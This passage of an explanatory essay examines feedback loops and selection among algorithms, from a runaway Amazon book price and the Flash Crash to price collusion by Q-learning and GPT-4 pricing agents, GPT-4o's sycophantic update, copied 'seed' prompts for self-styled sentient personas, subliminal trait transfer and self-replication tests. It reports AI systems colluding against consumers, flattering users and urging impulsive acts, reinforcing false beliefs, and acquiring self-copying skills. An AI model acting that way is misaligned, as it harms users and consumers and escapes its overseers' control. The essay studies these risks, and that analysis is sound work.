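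Control groups on platforms have the same spillover problem as the hospital's held-out patients, because the recommender learns from everyone. Luo, Yao and Zhang point out that spillover would make their estimates too low. They expect it to be small because the boosted group, a tenth of all users, supplied only a small part of the training data. After a full launch, however, the change would affect ten times as many users and produce about ten times as many responses for the system to learn from.

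Creators also respond to what a platform rewards. If a new ranking rule favours outrage for 1% of users, creators have little reason to change their work. If the rule applies to everyone, outrage can bring them a much larger audience, and all users may then see more of it. An experiment that assigns individual users to different feeds can't measure this effect, because the treatment and control groups draw on the same supply of posts.

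Assigning whole regions instead of individuals would reduce both problems if the platform also trained a separate recommender in each region. But the platform would have to wait months for creators and users to adapt, and each recommender would have less data to learn from.

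## Do pricing and trading algorithms reach outcomes nobody chose?

A company can at least decide how its own recommender learns. In a market, each company's algorithm reacts to prices and trades that other companies' algorithms produce, so nobody controls the whole feedback loop. Several markets have reached outcomes that no participant wanted. The causes differ, and some involve no learning.

| Mechanism | What happens | Main cases |
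|---|---|---|
| Coupled fixed rules | Each program's output is the other's input, and the rules never change | An Amazon book listing (2011), the Flash Crash (2010) |
| Changed inputs | The market moves away from the data behind a forecast | Zillow's home buying (2021) |
| Learned coordination | Competing programs learn to keep prices high | Simulated sellers, German petrol stations |
| Selection | Investors copy a profitable strategy until too many depend on it | Quantitative funds (August 2007) |

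### Two sellers and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology lab at Berkeley tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen tracked the two prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's.

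Each full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. The table applies the two rules to the first price the lab saw.

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First seen | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath reprices | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| profnath reprices | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook reprices | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

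The last figure is within two dollars of the price Eisen recorded at the end of the next day. Either rule would have been harmless against a seller with a fixed price. Together they raise prices without limit whenever the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Because profnath's discount is so small, any markup above 0.17% is enough. The arithmetic is the same as in a retraining loop with a feedback strength above 1, though neither program fitted a model.

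The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97, so presumably somebody had noticed. If the book had started at $134.97, the climb would have taken about 51 daily cycles. Eisen suspects that bordeebook did not own a copy and planned to buy one if somebody ordered it, which would explain the markup. The episode did little harm, since used copies were still cheap.

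### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4% fell another 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports the investigation by staff of the two federal market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary of the report.

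At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund group began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and finished in about 20 minutes. On an earlier occasion, the group had combined manual orders with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

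High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them starting at 2:41. They also traded heavily among themselves, which raised the volume and caused the program to sell faster. In 14 seconds, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Over roughly the same period, the price fell 1.7% in 15 seconds.

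A simplified version shows how a volume target can increase the volume it is based on. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading in the next minute, counting the sale itself and every resale. The feedback strength is then 0.09 × k. If k is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times its normal level. If k is 12, the feedback strength is 1.08, and both volume and the program's sales keep growing. High volume normally suggests plenty of buyers, but here much of it came from the same contracts passing back and forth.

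The program was not the only cause. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, while long-term sellers as a whole had sold more than 80,000, and worries about European debt had unsettled the market since morning. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by trading ahead of slower participants. A later version of the study, which uses records of individual transactions, adds that the most active of these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell.

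Neither the book price nor the crash required programs that learn. Programs following fixed instructions could still produce a result that their owners would have stopped if they had foreseen it. Tests on a single program would probably have missed the problem, because it arose only when several programs supplied one another's inputs.

### Zillow and a market that changed

Zillow, a US property website, started buying houses in 2018 to renovate and resell them. Its offers relied on a pricing algorithm and human analysts. In November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. The division that included home buying lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter. According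 to Michigan Public (2021), Zillow bought 9,680 homes in that quarter and sold 3,032. The third-quarter write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought that quarter.

Zillow Group's chief executive, Rich Barton, blamed the unpredictability of house prices. On the earnings call, the company said it had aimed for results within two percentage points of its target, but they had swung from +5.76% to an expected −5% to −7%. The market had changed, which is external shift for a forecasting model. Among homes priced between $250,000 and $500,000, the range in which Zillow seems to have bought most, annual growth in the number sold had dropped from a peak of 48% in May 2021 to about 3%, according to Bank of America figures cited by Fortune (2021).

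Investors who sued the company give a different account, summarised in court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) submitted to the US Supreme Court. No court has yet ruled on whether their allegations are true. The investors say that Zillow had fallen behind competitors and launched "Project Ketchup" to catch up. They say managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7%, and the number of purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also allegedly cut what it paid renovation contractors, many of whom then took less work, so unsold houses piled up just as the market slowed.

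These explanations are compatible. A forecasting error costs more if managers add to each offer, and a house left for months until a builder is available is exposed to price changes for longer. Zillow's statement also mentions renovation delays. But if the allegations about overlays are right, part of the loss came from managers' decisions to overrule the model, and distribution shift does not account for all of it.

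Home buying has a further difficulty even when the market is stable. Homeowners have information about their houses that the algorithm lacks, and they accept the offers that are too high. Suppose an algorithm's valuations are right on average, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5%. If owners accept every offer above the true value and refuse the rest, the company buys half the houses and overpays by 4% on average. If managers add 7% to every offer, it buys 92% of them and overpays by 7.8%. The number of purchases would nearly double, and a manager who tracked nothing else would take this for rising demand and count it as a success.

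Zillow's losses are therefore clear evidence that a forecast can fail expensively in a changing market. They are weak evidence of a feedback loop, because none of these accounts relies on Zillow's purchases having moved the prices it was trying to predict. Inman's *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (2021) reports that, despite the losses, Barton said the company would keep investing in the Zestimate, its public algorithmic estimate of what homes are worth.

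### How sellers learn to punish a price cut

Competing sellers earn more if they all keep prices high, but each can gain for a while by undercutting the others. Sellers who explicitly agree not to undercut each other form a cartel. When learning algorithms reach high prices although nobody designed them to, economists call it algorithmic collusion. In the best-known demonstration, a 2020 study, Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello let Q-learning algorithms set prices against one another in a simulated market.

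Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use the same market and give its demand formula. With two sellers and 100 potential customers, the number who buy from seller 1 is

q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two prices, and the 1 at the end stands for the option of buying nothing. Each unit costs the seller 1. These profits follow from the formula:

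| Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

When both sellers charge 1.47, neither can gain by changing its price alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. When both charge 1.92, together they earn as much as a monopolist who owned both. But either seller could then raise its profit from 33.7 to 41.0 by alone cutting its price to 1.66, so high prices last only if something deters sellers from cutting them.

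A threat of retaliation can make a price cut unprofitable. If a cut leads to even one round at the competitive price, the seller gains about 7 in profit this round and loses about 11.5 in the next. The cut is then worthwhile only if the seller weights next round's profit at less than about 63% of this round's.

The algorithms in the 2020 study could learn such retaliation because they stored the previous round's prices. Each kept a table with a value for every combination of those prices and its own next price. After each round, it moved the value for the combination it had just used towards the profit it had earned plus γ times the highest value in the table for the new prices. The algorithms often chose prices at random early in training, but did so less and less as it went on.

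Sellers could plausibly learn to punish price cuts because doing so raises their own profit. If the rival has cut to 1.66 and stays there, a seller earns 20.2 by remaining at 1.92 but 30.4 by cutting to 1.55, so it learns to respond to low prices with low prices. The value of cutting in the rival's table then falls, because cuts now lead to a less profitable situation. The price war need not last, since both sellers also learn that they earn more after returning to high prices.

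In a test, Calvano and co-authors forced one trained pricing algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm then cut its own price, and both returned to their earlier prices over several rounds. The researchers had not programmed these responses, and the algorithms could communicate only through prices.

### Petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) examined the stations' profit margins after that. They did not know which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as more frequent price changes. In areas with two competing stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. Stations without a local competitor showed no such rise.

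That pattern counts against the simplest innocent explanation, that the software merely helps a station judge its customers, because this would also help a station with no competitor or one whose rival sets prices by hand. The rise appeared only about a year after both stations had adopted the software, which is consistent with slow learning. But the researchers could not inspect the software. Two stations may have bought the same product, and its developer could have written a rule that keeps prices high without any learning. Fish and colleagues cite newer evidence from Adams and co-authors (2026) that firms that adopted AI pricing increased their markups faster than others. Firms that were going to raise prices anyway might also have been more likely to buy the software.

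### Pricing agents built on language models

Fish and colleagues replaced Q-learning with language models. In their main experiment, two copies of GPT-4 each set one price per round for 300 rounds. Each agent's prompt contained an instruction to maximise long-run profit, the last 100 rounds of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The prompt did not mention collusion, retaliation or the fact that the competitor was a computer.

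The researchers compared two prompts, with 21 runs each. One prompt repeated that the agent should protect profitability. The other encouraged it to try risky or aggressive options and mentioned that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the first prompt, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge, and total profits were close to a monopolist's.

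To find out why, the researchers split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Because written reasoning may not explain behaviour, they also reset the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence, such as a warning against drastic price cuts, and let it choose again. Prices were substantially higher. The agents also tended to follow a competitor's price down or up for several rounds, and did so more strongly under the prompt that produced higher prices.

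The experiment shows that worry about a price war can raise prices. It is less clear how much of the original result this worry explains, since fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned a price war. But an agent can avoid price cuts without using those words, and Fish and colleagues found that the high-price prompt also led agents to write more about maintaining prices.

Language models can also limit competition without agreeing on a price. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) put them in markets for several goods, where each agent chose how much of each good to produce and the total supply of a good determined its price. The agents divided the goods among themselves, so each faced less competition in its part of the market.

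A company could end up with a collusive prompt through selection, but not necessarily by testing prompts on its own. In each run of the main experiment, both sellers used the same prompt. A company that tries a high-price prompt alone, against a competitor who keeps undercutting it, may earn less and drop the prompt. In the table above, the seller who stays at 1.92 while the other cuts to 1.66 earns only 20.2. But a software supplier that serves both sellers could compare whole markets, and would find that each client earns 33.7 with high prices and 22.2 with competitive ones. If it kept the version that earned its clients more, it would select for high prices without knowing why that version earned more.

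### Long training, poor exploration and identical algorithms

Critics of the Q-learning results object that such algorithms need far too much training. Calvano and co-authors' sellers typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, and no shop would accept random prices for that long. A competitor who understood the algorithm could also exploit it. Fish and colleagues agree that these are real barriers to adoption, but argue that language models avoid them because they are already trained and can handle many situations. Their language-model agents reached high prices within 300 rounds. The result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and in auctions, where Q-learning had earlier produced similar coordination.

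A deeper objection is that some apparent collusion is actually poor learning. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that high prices can result from algorithms that explore too little. Suppose a seller keeps one estimate of what each price earns, whatever its rival last charged. It tries 1.66 while the rival is charging 1.47 and earns only 19.4. Later, both sellers are charging 1.92. A price of 1.66 would now earn the seller 41.0, but it has almost stopped experimenting, so it doesn't find out and stays at 1.92. Both sellers profit from the high prices, although neither would punish the other for a price cut.

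An outsider who saw only the prices could not tell whether they resulted from retaliation or from outdated estimates. Forcing a price cut could distinguish the two, because sellers that coordinate will respond to it and sellers with outdated estimates may not. Calvano and co-authors' test supports retaliation in their own simulation, but it doesn't show what happens with other algorithms.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji found both routes in a simulated financial market. Their Q-learning traders had private information about an asset's value but traded on it less aggressively than competing traders would have. This kept the price further from the asset's true value and let them share larger profits at other investors' expense. Under some conditions, they held back because unusual price movements triggered a period of aggressive trading, which acted as a threat. Under others, they held back because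 they had the same learning bias. They gave a low value to an aggressive trade that lost money through bad luck and rarely tried it again, so the error remained, whereas they repeated a trade that did well through luck until they had corrected its value. More capable traders would compete harder where this bias was the cause.

Experiments with identical agents could also exaggerate the risk, because real competitors differ from one another and two copies of one model may predict each other unusually easily. Fish and colleagues report that their results hold with different pricing algorithms, unequal demand and random noise, although a few laboratory combinations can't represent every market. Researchers have not settled the matter. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites the studies that found collusion alongside *Collusion by mistake* and *On the fragility of AI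 agent collusion*. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) already looks for ways to prevent collusion.

Language models weaken the objection about training time more than the doubts about real markets, where sellers enter and leave, costs change, and customers can respond to a high price by looking elsewhere. The petrol stations are important evidence because they were real businesses, but they sold an almost identical product at publicly visible prices, which makes coordination unusually easy.

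### A strategy that too many funds copied

In the second week of August 2007, several quantitative hedge funds, which choose investments by computer model, suffered large losses within days while the share market as a whole moved much less. Khandani and Lo suggested in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* that one or more funds had quickly sold a large portfolio, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. In their account, this pushed prices against every fund with similar holdings, and some of those funds then sold as well. Much of the loss reversed that Friday.

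Khandani and Lo could not see the funds' actual positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling those that had done well. The strategy would have lost heavily on the same days, and its average return had shrunk greatly since the mid-1990s. They therefore presented the forced sale as a hypothesis that fits the evidence.

Selection could explain how so many funds came to hold similar positions. Investors move money to strategies that have done well, and rival funds copy those strategies. But copying changes the conditions that made a strategy profitable. Suppose a strategy returns 10% a year minus one percentage point for every $1 billion invested in it. With $1 billion it returns 9%, and with $8 billion only 2%. The earlier Price equation calculations kept each variant's copying rate fixed, whereas here a strategy's advantage shrinks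 as it spreads.

Borrowing can delay the point at which shrinking returns lead investors to stop copying a strategy. If the strategy's return falls to 2%, a fund can still earn 10% on its own money, ignoring interest, by holding $5 of investments for every $1 of its own. If those investments then fall by 4%, they are worth $4.80 and the fund's own money shrinks to $0.80, so it holds six times its own money. To return to five times, it has to sell $0.80 of investments, a sixth of what it has left.

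Funds with the same holdings and the same borrowing would all have to sell a sixth of those holdings at the same time. Each round of selling would be smaller than the one before if the sales lowered prices by less than 4%, and larger if they lowered prices by more. A fund could not easily know how many others held the same shares. It could not have seen the danger in past returns either, because a crowded strategy can earn steady profits until someone has to sell.

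### Trading halts

During the Flash Crash, one trading halt helped and another did harm. The helpful one came at 2:45:28 p.m., when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Sellers eased off, buyers returned, and the price stabilised soon after trading resumed. It then recovered even though the selling program kept running until about 2:51.

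Meanwhile, many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had their own automatic pauses, which took them out of the market while others kept trading. Some orders could then be matched only with "stub quotes", placeholder prices that nobody expects to use, and shares sold for a penny or for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from earlier levels. Pausing the whole market at once helps, but a fall can get worse if only the buyers pause.

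In 2010, the SEC and the exchanges introduced a trial rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10% in the previous five. The rule caught sudden moves, but a share that fell steadily by 9% every five minutes would never have triggered it and would have lost about two-thirds of its value in an hour. Exchanges later replaced the rule with price bands that block trades too far from recent prices. Neither approach would have prevented the losses of August 2007, which built up over several days, or Zillow's, which took months. When algorithms coordinate to keep prices high, they don't trigger a halt because the prices stay steady.

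### Limits on prices and experiments

A price cap would have stopped the book's price spiral within a day of the price reaching it. Fish and colleagues note that many commercial pricing tools already let sellers set one. A cap offers little protection against coordination, however, because sellers will usually set it well above the competitive price.

Operators can also control how an algorithm experiments. If it must keep trying lower prices at random, it will correct outdated estimates such as the 19.4 in the earlier example. But if its competitor punishes cuts, it will learn from the same experiments that cuts are unprofitable. Forced exploration therefore counters high prices caused by poor learning but may do nothing about those that depend on retaliation. It also costs money, and a company that benefits from high prices has no reason to pay for it unless a regulator requires it.

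Restrictions on prompts look no easier to enforce. The prompt that brought prices close to monopoly level in Fish and colleagues' experiment only told the agent to avoid undermining profitability, and a law could hardly forbid that. A regulator could instead test the software's behaviour by forcing a price cut in a simulation and checking how other agents respond, though the test's reliability would depend on how closely the simulated competitors resembled real ones. A paper cited in *How language model agents reshape price competition* calls for AI agents to be certified before they make market decisions.

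### Competition law

US and EU competition law mainly prohibits agreements and other deliberate coordination between competitors, so companies that use a shared algorithm to fix prices can break the law. High prices that separate algorithms reach without an agreement are generally not illegal in themselves. A California law in force since January 2026 explicitly extends the state's rules to pricing algorithms that competitors share, but it does not cover most coordination that algorithms learn independently either.

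Enforcement officials have become less patient with companies that claim not to know how their software works. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Companies are therefore under pressure to examine their pricing systems, but they might find only an instruction to maximise profit and a model with a learned tendency to avoid price cuts. Courts would then have to decide whether a company that discovers this and keeps using the software has chosen the result.

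## Are chatbot variants already selected for spreading?

Deployed language models vary because companies run many versions and users add their own prompts. Lewontin's other conditions for selection are that some variants survive or get copied more than others, and that copies inherit their traits. Whether language models meet these conditions depends on what spreads. Companies copy model versions, users copy prompts, training data can carry a trait from one model to another, and an agent with access to servers might copy itself.

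### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and updated it several times. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

For each update, OpenAI starts from a base model and trains it on good answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect how the model behaves.

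The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up. Suppose a frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. Three changes each shift 15% of the total weight from the main signal to user ratings.

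| Changes included | Weight on user ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| One | 15% | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Two | 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Three | 45% | 0.62 | 0.68 |

A team that tested any one change, or even any two, would still see the frank answer win. With all three, training favours flattery.

OpenAI's explanation is consistent with the experiments in which Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated user feedback. But OpenAI calls it an early assessment and doesn't report comparing the update with an otherwise identical one that lacked the thumbs-up data, so it is unclear how much that data contributed.

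### Why the tests passed it

The update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of tasks before release, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy. In the A/B test, the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI bases such tests on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The A/B test was a poor independent check because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had trained the model to get.

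Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the positive test results, and released the update because users liked it, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

OpenAI monitored the update for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it tried to reduce the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

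The release meets Lewontin's conditions for one round of selection. Two versions differed, users' approval helped one replace the other, and every copy in use had the same fault. Within two days, a trait that nobody had chosen reached a service with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI then withdrew that version, so it did not become the starting point for the next. The episode supports the domestication argument in one respect, since OpenAI controlled every copy and could recall them all. But despite that control, OpenAI still selected a trait that its tests did not measure.

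OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its review, and says it will block a launch based on testers' judgement even when A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could penalise flattery that users later regret, but if Krueger and colleagues are right, it could also reward a model for changing what satisfies users.

### Attachment and retirement

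OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. Users protested, and the company brought the model back for paying subscribers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), some people had become attached to its people-pleasing style. OpenAI (2026) says in its retirement notice of 29 January that some subscribers wanted more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational warmth.

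OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after first removing it. Business and education customers could still use it in customised chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). OpenAI justified the retirement by noting that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. This figure probably understates the attachment among people who could choose the model, because OpenAI had restored it only for subscribers.

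Users' attachment kept one variant in use for longer than the company had planned, which is a difference in survival. If later models had inherited nothing from it, this would only have delayed its removal. But OpenAI says users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which got changes to their personality and controls for warmth. Designers carried something users liked about the old model into new ones, so all three conditions hold, with inheritance happening through people's decisions.

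This is still weak selection. OpenAI doesn't say that the newer models also inherited GPT-4o's sycophancy, and a chatbot can be warm without flattering people. The feedback didn't make GPT-4o's successors permanent either. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than a month after it removed GPT-4o.

### Personas that users copied

A chatbot can also take on a persona, a character it keeps up throughout a conversation, and users can copy the prompt that produces it. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that claimed to be self-aware and kept returning to spirals, recursion and mystical ideas. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to produce such a persona in a new chat. They also made "spores", stored descriptions that let someone continue a particular persona, sometimes in another company's model. Some users set up forums and websites to share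 both.

Lopez gathered the cases by hand from hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. Almost no cases appeared before January 2025. They became much more common at the start of April and less common after OpenAI first removed GPT-4o in August. The increase came before the sycophantic update, so Lopez suspects an earlier update, released on 27 March. A feature released on 10 April that let ChatGPT remember past chats may also have contributed.

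Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Lopez searched for people who posted about their personas, so the sample leaves out those who kept them private or lost interest. The sample also has no comparison group, so it can't establish that drug use, mental illness or an interest in mysticism makes someone more susceptible, though Lopez noticed all three. Lopez inferred from circumstantial evidence that most cases involved GPT-4o. The judgement that most of these relationships harm the user is Lopez's own, based mainly on the false beliefs that the personas reinforced.

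The seed prompts vary, and they retain some of their effect when reused. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and they brought out a similar persona about half the time. Nobody has counted how often users copied each seed, so it is unknown whether some spread faster because of their content.

Sustained spread also requires each successful user to lead, on average, to at least one more. Suppose a seed works for half of the people who try it, and one in ten of these successful users reposts it. An average of 20 people must then try the seed from each post, because 20 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1. With fewer than 20, each chain of copying would eventually die out, although new cases could keep appearing if the model produced such personas without a seed.

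That second source could explain much of the pattern. Lopez thinks the main themes arose independently in most cases, and reports that some users were upset to find other people posting what they had taken for their own insights. If one model gives thousands of users similar ideas, their personas will resemble one another even without copying. The drop in August also fits this explanation, because OpenAI had removed the common source. Researchers could test the explanation by checking archived seeds for shared accidents of wording, such as the same misprint. These would indicate copying, whereas shared themes could come from the model.

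One commenter on Lopez's essay argued that many users sincerely believe they are helping a sentient being in trouble, so their behaviour is misguided altruism and the comparison with parasites is unhelpful. Lopez replied that people can spread something harmful for good reasons, and that the chatbots also encouraged an inflated sense of importance. Either motive is compatible with selection. A prompt that persuades people it deserves help may be copied more, whether or not its claims are true.

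A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, tries to make the comparison with parasites testable. It identifies the thing that spreads as the pattern of text and ideas, and treats the persona as a symptom. A persona could therefore express friendly intentions while the pattern that produces it harms people. The essay expects the route of spread to affect how harmful a pattern becomes:

- A persona that depends on a long private relationship needs a user who can keep chatting, which favours milder effects.
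- A persona that spreads through public posts needs the user only for as long as the posting continues, so it can do more harm.
- Text that reaches a future model's training data no longer needs the user at all, so this route sets the weakest limit on harm.

The essay predicts that if selection is strong, distinct strains should have developed for different routes by late 2026. If the personas still look much alike, or the same ones use several routes, that would count against the theory. But the essay gives no counts for 2025 to compare with later ones. It also acknowledges that users can freely mix these texts and companies replace the underlying models within months, which could end a lineage before it adapts.

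### A trait hidden in numbers

Copied prompts contain text that people can read and moderators can delete. In 2025, Cloud and co-authors found that a model can also pass on a trait through data that seem to have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt that it loves owls.
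2. The teacher continues sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. The researchers discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. They train a "student", which starts from the same base model as the teacher, on the remaining sequences. The student never receives the instruction about owls.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it often names the owl.

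Researchers disagree about the mechanism. One proposal is that a single internal quantity in a model can affect several outputs. As a simplified example, suppose one such quantity makes a model more likely to write both "owl" and the number 87. The instruction about owls increases this quantity, so the teacher writes 87 more often. Training the student on the teacher's numbers increases the same quantity in the student, which makes it more likely to write "owl" too. In a different model, 87 might have no connection with owls. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank et al., 2026) argues instead that the student learns an internal direction that approximates the effect of the teacher's whole system prompt.

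Early results suggested that transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model. Blank and co-authors trained Qwen students on numbers from OLMo teachers, and the reverse, for three animals and found no transfer. When the OLMo teacher was told to love cats, for instance, the Qwen student named cats in 1.2% of answers, compared with 2.0% before training.

The requirement now looks less strict. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer between models that differ in their initial parameters, training data, size or architecture. Some of the student models learned from the teacher's full set of probabilities for each next word, which contain much more information than a list of numbers. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between different base models.

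*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in Qwen and Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1, and found that it depended heavily on context. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same system prompt as its training, but in only 12.9% without that prompt. The untrained model named it in 8.9%.

LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small adapter whose "rank" limits how complex the change can be. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. They concluded that the whole effect was a by-product of LoRA.

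Feng and colleagues dispute this. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the smallest adapters transferred the trait most strongly. With 25,800 sequences from a teacher told to love cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, while a student with all its weights trained did so only 3% of the time. Training all the weights also transferred the trait strongly when there were 500,000 different sequences, but repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect.

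Their main finding is that regularisation, which Hardt uses to make retraining loops settle, made subliminal learning stronger, possibly because these preferences are simple changes to a model and regularisation favours simple changes over memorising individual examples. The same data can therefore be almost harmless under one training method and pass on a trait under another, so developers cannot tell which will happen by inspecting the data alone.

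Subliminal learning is not a form of model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) points out that the trait passed to the student can be harmless and that the student's performance need not get worse.

Selection over many rounds also requires the trait to survive repeated copying. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained chains of models, each on data from the previous one. When the first model trained this way picked up the trait, it weakened slowly along the chain but did not disappear. The paper also cites an experiment in which seven traits usually faded or stayed level. In the few runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing deteriorated.

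A trait that is inherited imperfectly will persist only if models with it are copied more often than others. If one in ten copies loses the trait each round, models with it must be copied at least 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as often as the others, or the trait will disappear. A favourite animal is unlikely to provide such an advantage. It could still spread alongside a useful trait, for example if developers chose a teacher model because it was good at mathematics and used it to write training data for many other models.

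These experiments therefore show that models can inherit traits, but they do not test selection, because the researchers chose every teacher. They also mostly concern simple preferences. Feng and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Dubiński and co-authors on the transfer of learned capabilities and hidden triggers, but say it is still unknown which complex behaviours can spread this way.

### Skills for self-copying

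In all of these cases, a person runs the training or pastes the prompt. An agent that could copy itself to other computers might spread without that help. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures the skills such an agent would need. Models' success rate in its tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that success in controlled tests does not mean a model could replicate under real conditions.

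The rise matters even though the skills are separate, because gains on each step multiply. If replication required five independent steps, an agent with a 5% success rate on each would complete all five about once in 3 million attempts. At 60%, it would do so about once in 13. But an agent that always succeeds on three steps and always fails on the other two also averages 60%, and it can't replicate at all. An agent that can retry failed steps may do better than these estimates.

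Even complete success would show only that a model can reproduce. Selection can't favor one exact copy of a model over another until their instructions, memories or parameters differ.

### Who does the copying

The cases meet Lewontin's conditions to different degrees, and the evidence for unequal spread differs most.

| Case | Variation | Unequal survival or copying | Inheritance | Who decides |
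|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT versions | Yes | Yes, in OpenAI's own accounts | Through reused models and design choices | The company |
| Persona prompts | Yes | Plausible, but nobody has counted | Partial; seeds worked about half the time | Users and forum moderators |
| Traits in generated data | Yes, set up by researchers | Not tested | Yes, under some conditions | Researchers and developers |
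| Self-copying agents | Possible | No evidence in the skill tests | Possible | Perhaps nobody |

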